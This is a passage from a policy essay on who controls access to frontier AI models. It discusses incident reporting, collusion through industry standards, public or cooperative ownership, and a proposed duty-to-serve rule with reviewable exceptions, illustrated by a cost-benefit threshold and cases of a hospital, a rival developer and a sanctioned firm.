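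The companies' record before October gives little reason to trust voluntary disclosure. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached a government health website, and then wrote to a public inbox. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* found that existing rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations either. A company has even more reason to keep quiet about a customer it refused unfairly, because the customer may never learn why it was refused. But legislators could fairly easily extend incident reporting to access decisions by requiring suppliers to report any suspension that disrupts a hospital, a power company or a public agency.

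OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body since July, and Görgen expects it by early 2027. A shared standard might replace several sets of entry requirements with one. It might also let competitors agree on whom to refuse, so that a customer rejected by one company would be rejected by the others too. Members of the Associated Press once used similar rules to shut out rival newspapers, until competition law stopped them. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, along with a special regulator and protection from state laws. Competitors may need some legal protection to share warnings about dangerous users, but not to agree on which customers to serve.

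### Public ownership

Sam Altman has suggested giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI through a fund that could pay Americans a share of the returns, according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The idea is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress. A stake of that size would bring in money but would not let the government decide whom OpenAI serves. It might even make access decisions less fair, because the officials who vet the users of every company's models would work for a government that profits when OpenAI does better than Anthropic.

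Full ownership would give the public control. When the British Post Office took over the country's private telegraph companies in 1870, it charged one shilling for twenty words at any distance, extended the lines to places the companies had neglected, and gave newspapers cheap rates. An American public owner would also have to respect constitutional rights, as the Memphis utility did, so Parler would have had a much better case against a government cloud than against Amazon.

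The British government paid far more for the telegraphs than it had expected, and the service usually lost money. Frontier AI would cost vastly more and would need new investment every year. Political control is a more serious objection to public ownership. In August a federal judge found that the US government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. If that government had owned the leading developers, it could have punished its critics by closing their accounts. Foreign customers would be even worse off, because they would have no vote and few rights in American courts.

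A public option avoids some of this by competing with private suppliers instead of replacing them. Narechania and Sitaraman want a public cloud that keeps prices down and is open to people the private companies turn away. They warn that it should not simply rent computers from the same few providers. Public computing programmes already exist in several countries, but they are small and buy their chips from Nvidia.

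Users could also own a service. Some early American turnpikes and canals were monopolies whose voting rules gave power to the people who used them. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own together. Unlike AWS customers, the members would set the rules for access and could change them. A cooperative this size would help researchers but not a company that needs the newest restricted model.

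### How to refuse dangerous users but not competitors

Narechania and Sitaraman propose that providers accept all customers, with limited exceptions. Without exceptions, such a duty would have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos to criminals. The same article also suggests that licensing users of clouds or models could keep out people without training. The two proposals are compatible only if someone defines the exceptions.

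Airlines offer a precedent. They are common carriers, but American law lets them refuse a passenger they judge might endanger safety. Courts have upheld these refusals when they were reasonable given what the airline knew at the time, but not when they were arbitrary.

Even an honest company will draw the line in the wrong place if it considers only its own gains and losses. Suppose that serving a genuine applicant is worth *B* to society, that misuse would cost society *H*, and that the chance of misuse is *p*. On average, serving the applicant does more good than harm if

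*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

In a hypothetical case, a hospital would gain $2 million from finding its security flaws, and misuse would cause $100 million in damage. Society should accept a misuse risk of up to about 2 percent. But the developer would earn only $20,000 from the hospital and might bear $10 million of the damage, so it would refuse at any risk above 0.2 percent. For a customer worth $5 million to it, the developer would accept a risk of up to 33 percent. Even if serving that customer were worth $10 million to society, the right limit would be 9 percent. The rule therefore has to make the developer serve some small customers it would rather refuse and turn away some large ones.

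One rule would require a large supplier to serve every applicant that meets its published terms, unless the law forbids the sale, the applicant presents a specific security risk that no condition short of refusal would control, or the supplier has no capacity left after filling orders in a published sequence. The supplier would have to record its reason when it decides, so that it could not substitute a better one later. In an emergency, it could suspend a customer first and justify the suspension within a few days. An independent reviewer with security clearance would hear appeals.

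A hospital applies for a restricted hacking model to test its own systems. The developer refuses because nobody at the hospital is trained to use the model or keep it secure. That concern is legitimate, but a condition milder than refusal would address it, so the developer must let an approved security company run the tests. If the developer instead says it has no capacity, the reviewer checks the queue. The reviewer rejects the refusal if a later applicant got access before the hospital, particularly if the developer owns shares in that applicant.

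**The rival developer** wants an ordinary commercial model for its coding tool, and the supplier fears that the rival will use the answers to train a model of its own. The reviewer checks how the supplier treats other customers that send similar requests. If the supplier gives them access with a ban on such training and some monitoring, the rival gets the same terms. The supplier can refuse if its records show that the rival is already copying the model. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have justified cutting off Windsurf by saying it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, but its shortage of computing capacity might have been a good defence, if its records supported that claim.

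Refusing access is sometimes both prudent and profitable. A rival that asks for a dangerous model may be careless with it. The supplier should be free to refuse, even if it is glad to, provided it would have refused any other company on the same evidence.

The sanctioned firm can't win its appeal, because the reviewer has no power to order a supplier to break the law. But the supplier has to name the law, stop only the services that law covers, and return the firm's data if that is legal. Microsoft would probably have struggled to name a law that required it to suspend Nayara. A government could help by ruling quickly on doubtful cases and protecting suppliers that follow its advice. A firm that thinks the sanctions themselves are wrong has to raise that with the government.

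| Applicant | Acceptable reason to refuse | Unacceptable reason | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | It can't use the model safely, even with help | It is too small to be worth the trouble | Access through an approved security company |
| **Rival developer** | Evidence that it is copying the model | It competes with the supplier or its partners | The same terms as similar customers |
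| **Sanctioned firm** | A law that forbids the service | A guess that some law might | Refusal, limited to what the law covers |

The main weakness is the reviewer's limited expertise. A developer knows far more than any outsider about what its newest model can do, so a reviewer who can't test the model will tend to accept the developer's account of its risks. The reviewer would do better on questions about capacity and rivals, where the evidence is mostly queues, contracts and how the developer treats other customers. An American reviewer might also have no duty to hear foreign applicants, and could not overturn an order like the one that closed Fable 5. Reviewing the government's own decisions would take a separate law, like the one Anthropic asked for in June.

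### Rules that favour the largest firms

Rules meant to restrain powerful companies can end up protecting them. Suppose that keeping records, answering appeals and paying auditors costs $5 million a year. That is 0.025 percent of revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion a year, but 25 percent for a start-up that brings in $20 million. Some start-ups would give up or sell themselves to the large developer.

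Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small suppliers. California's frontier AI law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Digital Markets Act targets very large platforms. These exemptions don't help small customers, who are also burdened by the rules. A two-person security company may find it harder to collect the documents for an access application than to do the work it needs access for.

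Secrecy has a similar effect. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its secret framework for testing models. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews. Companies that have read the rules can prepare their security and tests months ahead, while others may learn what the government wants only when their models are ready to sell.

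Even if the tests have to stay secret, the government could publish who can apply, how long a decision takes and where to appeal, both for this framework and for Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws.

Narechania and Sitaraman reject the argument that governments should wait until the industry settles down, because waiting favours the largest firms, which use the time to gain the political power to block regulation. They think the industry's structure is already stable enough to regulate, even though the models change every few months. That seems right for lithography, chips and clouds, where the leading companies have held their positions for years. It is less convincing for models, where the best open-weight alternative was only about three months behind in December. A detailed duty to serve might be out of date there before the first appeal was over.
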